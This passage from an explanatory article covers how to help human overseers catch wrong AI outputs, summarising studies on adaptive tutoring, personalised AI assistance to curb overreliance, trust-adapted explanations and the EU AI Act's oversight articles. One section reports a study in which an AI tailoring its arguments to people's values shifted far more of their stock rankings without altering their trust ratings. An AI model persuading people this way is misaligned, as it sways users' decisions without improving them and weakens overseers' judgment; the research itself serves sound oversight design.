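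new L = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]

Tithi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, set g at 30% and s at 10%. With these values, a student who starts at 50% rises to 75% after one right answer and 90% after two, or falls to about 13% after one wrong answer. (The full method also adds a small chance that the student learns the rule along the way.)

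The study tested the method on students in a university logic course. Students with low estimates got nearly complete solutions and filled in the missing reasons, while those with higher estimates got solutions with mistakes to find and correct. On a later test, students given these matched tasks scored 72.3 out of 100, compared with 65.7 for students given tasks at random. Students using a second adaptive system, which learned from earlier students' results, scored 72.5. The score combined accuracy, speed and the length of the solution, and accuracy alone did not differ significantly. The benefit of adapting also did not differ significantly between stronger and weaker students.

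An overseer's verdicts are weaker evidence of skill than a student's answers. Someone who guesses whether to accept or reject is right half the time, so g is 50% and one right verdict raises L only from 50% to 64%. Worse, a programmer who accepts everything will look skilled as long as the agent is right. If the shop withdrew explanations after 50 correct acceptances, it could be withdrawing them from someone who never checks anything.

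The tutor also knows at once whether a step in a logic problem is valid, whereas the shop may not learn that a refund was wrong until weeks later, if ever.

### Systems that learn from a person's errors

The shop could get better information by occasionally asking programmers to review a fix that it knows is broken. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, used this idea in timed logic puzzles about choosing medicines for imaginary aliens. In their first experiment, with 147 people, two questions with deliberately wrong AI suggestions were enough to sort people into a more and a less overreliant half with 92% accuracy. This took about six minutes, and adding personality questionnaires did not improve the prediction.

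The second experiment used these questions to choose the kind of help 526 people received. Overreliers saw the AI's suggestion and explanation before answering if the AI was confident, and saw neither if it wasn't. The other participants usually saw the suggestion before answering, but on easy questions where the AI was confident, they had to answer before seeing it. The table shows people's accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points.

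| | Overreliers | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised help | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| AI suggestion always shown first | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Kind of help chosen at random | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Personalised help made overreliers significantly more accurate, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy across all participants. The other participants were no more accurate with it, and they took longer per question (51 seconds) than when they always saw the suggestion first (44 seconds).

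The experiment's design also favoured personalised help. The simulated AI was uncertain whenever its suggestion was completely wrong, so the system could hide every such suggestion from overreliers. Real models are sometimes confident and wrong, and overreliers would still see those errors if the system hid only uncertain answers.

Buçinca, Swaroop and their colleagues trained a system to select which kind of help to give, using decisions by 142 people who chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. According to Harvard's engineering school, the system shows a full recommendation, gives a partial explanation or withholds the answer, depending on the person's skill in a first test, their need for cognition and the AI's confidence. In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version trained to maximise accuracy led to significantly better decisions than fixed kinds of support.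 A version trained to help people learn the task helped only those with a low need for cognition, and only in the smaller experiment.

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt and Chen, 2023) describes a system that starts with no information about the person. It tries different kinds of support and gradually favours those that lead to better decisions. The system doesn't need questionnaires or job titles, but the person has to make some decisions with unhelpful support while it learns.

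People's reactions may also change during that time. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) object in *Adjust for Trust* that such a system assumes a person will keep responding to each kind of support in the same way. The puzzle experiment supports their objection. Among people who were not prone to overreliance, those who got personalised help followed completely wrong suggestions 41% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got a random mix. Swaroop and colleagues think the mix taught people to verify suggestions, while switching early to personalised help left some people either following the AI or ignoring it. The finding is exploratory, but it suggests that help chosen for a careful person can make them less careful.

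Srinivasan and Thomason adapted explanations to people's trust in the AI, which changes more quickly than skill. After each question, people learned the right answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. If trust was below 5, the AI's next suggestion came with an explanation that supported it. If trust was above 8, the next suggestion came with reasons why it might be wrong. In a test with a small Llama model, 60 people answered school science questions. The table covers cases where their first answer differed from the AI's.

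| | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Doctors who diagnosed written cases with a simulated AI also did better with adapted explanations, but always showing them a supporting explanation lowered their accuracy. A ten-second pause with no added text also reduced overreliance when people's trust was high, so some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. The method would be hard to use at work because overseers rarely learn the right answer after each verdict, and none of the researchers' attempts to estimate trust from people's past interactions worked well enough to replace asking them.

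A system that has learned what helps someone with one task may choose badly for another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, language-model explanations helped people with law-school questions, but on visual puzzles people were no more accurate with the explanations than with the AI's answer alone.

Information about a person can also make an explanation more persuasive without making it more useful. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people ranked three stocks that had no single correct order, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to their values and circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness and correctness did not detectably change. A company that personalises explanations should test them on outputs with known errors, because satisfaction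 surveys could easily miss this influence.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates how much support overseers get, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. An online shop's refund code would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and must cover matters such as the system's accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight.

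Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system.

Neither article sets a length for explanations. A provider could supply the required concise and complete instructions and still show either a page of reasoning or one line with each output. The more useful test under Article 14 is whether overseers can recognise a wrong output and reject it. Buçinca, quoted by Harvard SEAS, warns that rules like these tend to assume that adding a person will reduce errors, which may not happen if nobody designs how the person and the AI work together.

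Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Organisations should check the current consolidated text before relying on either set of dates.
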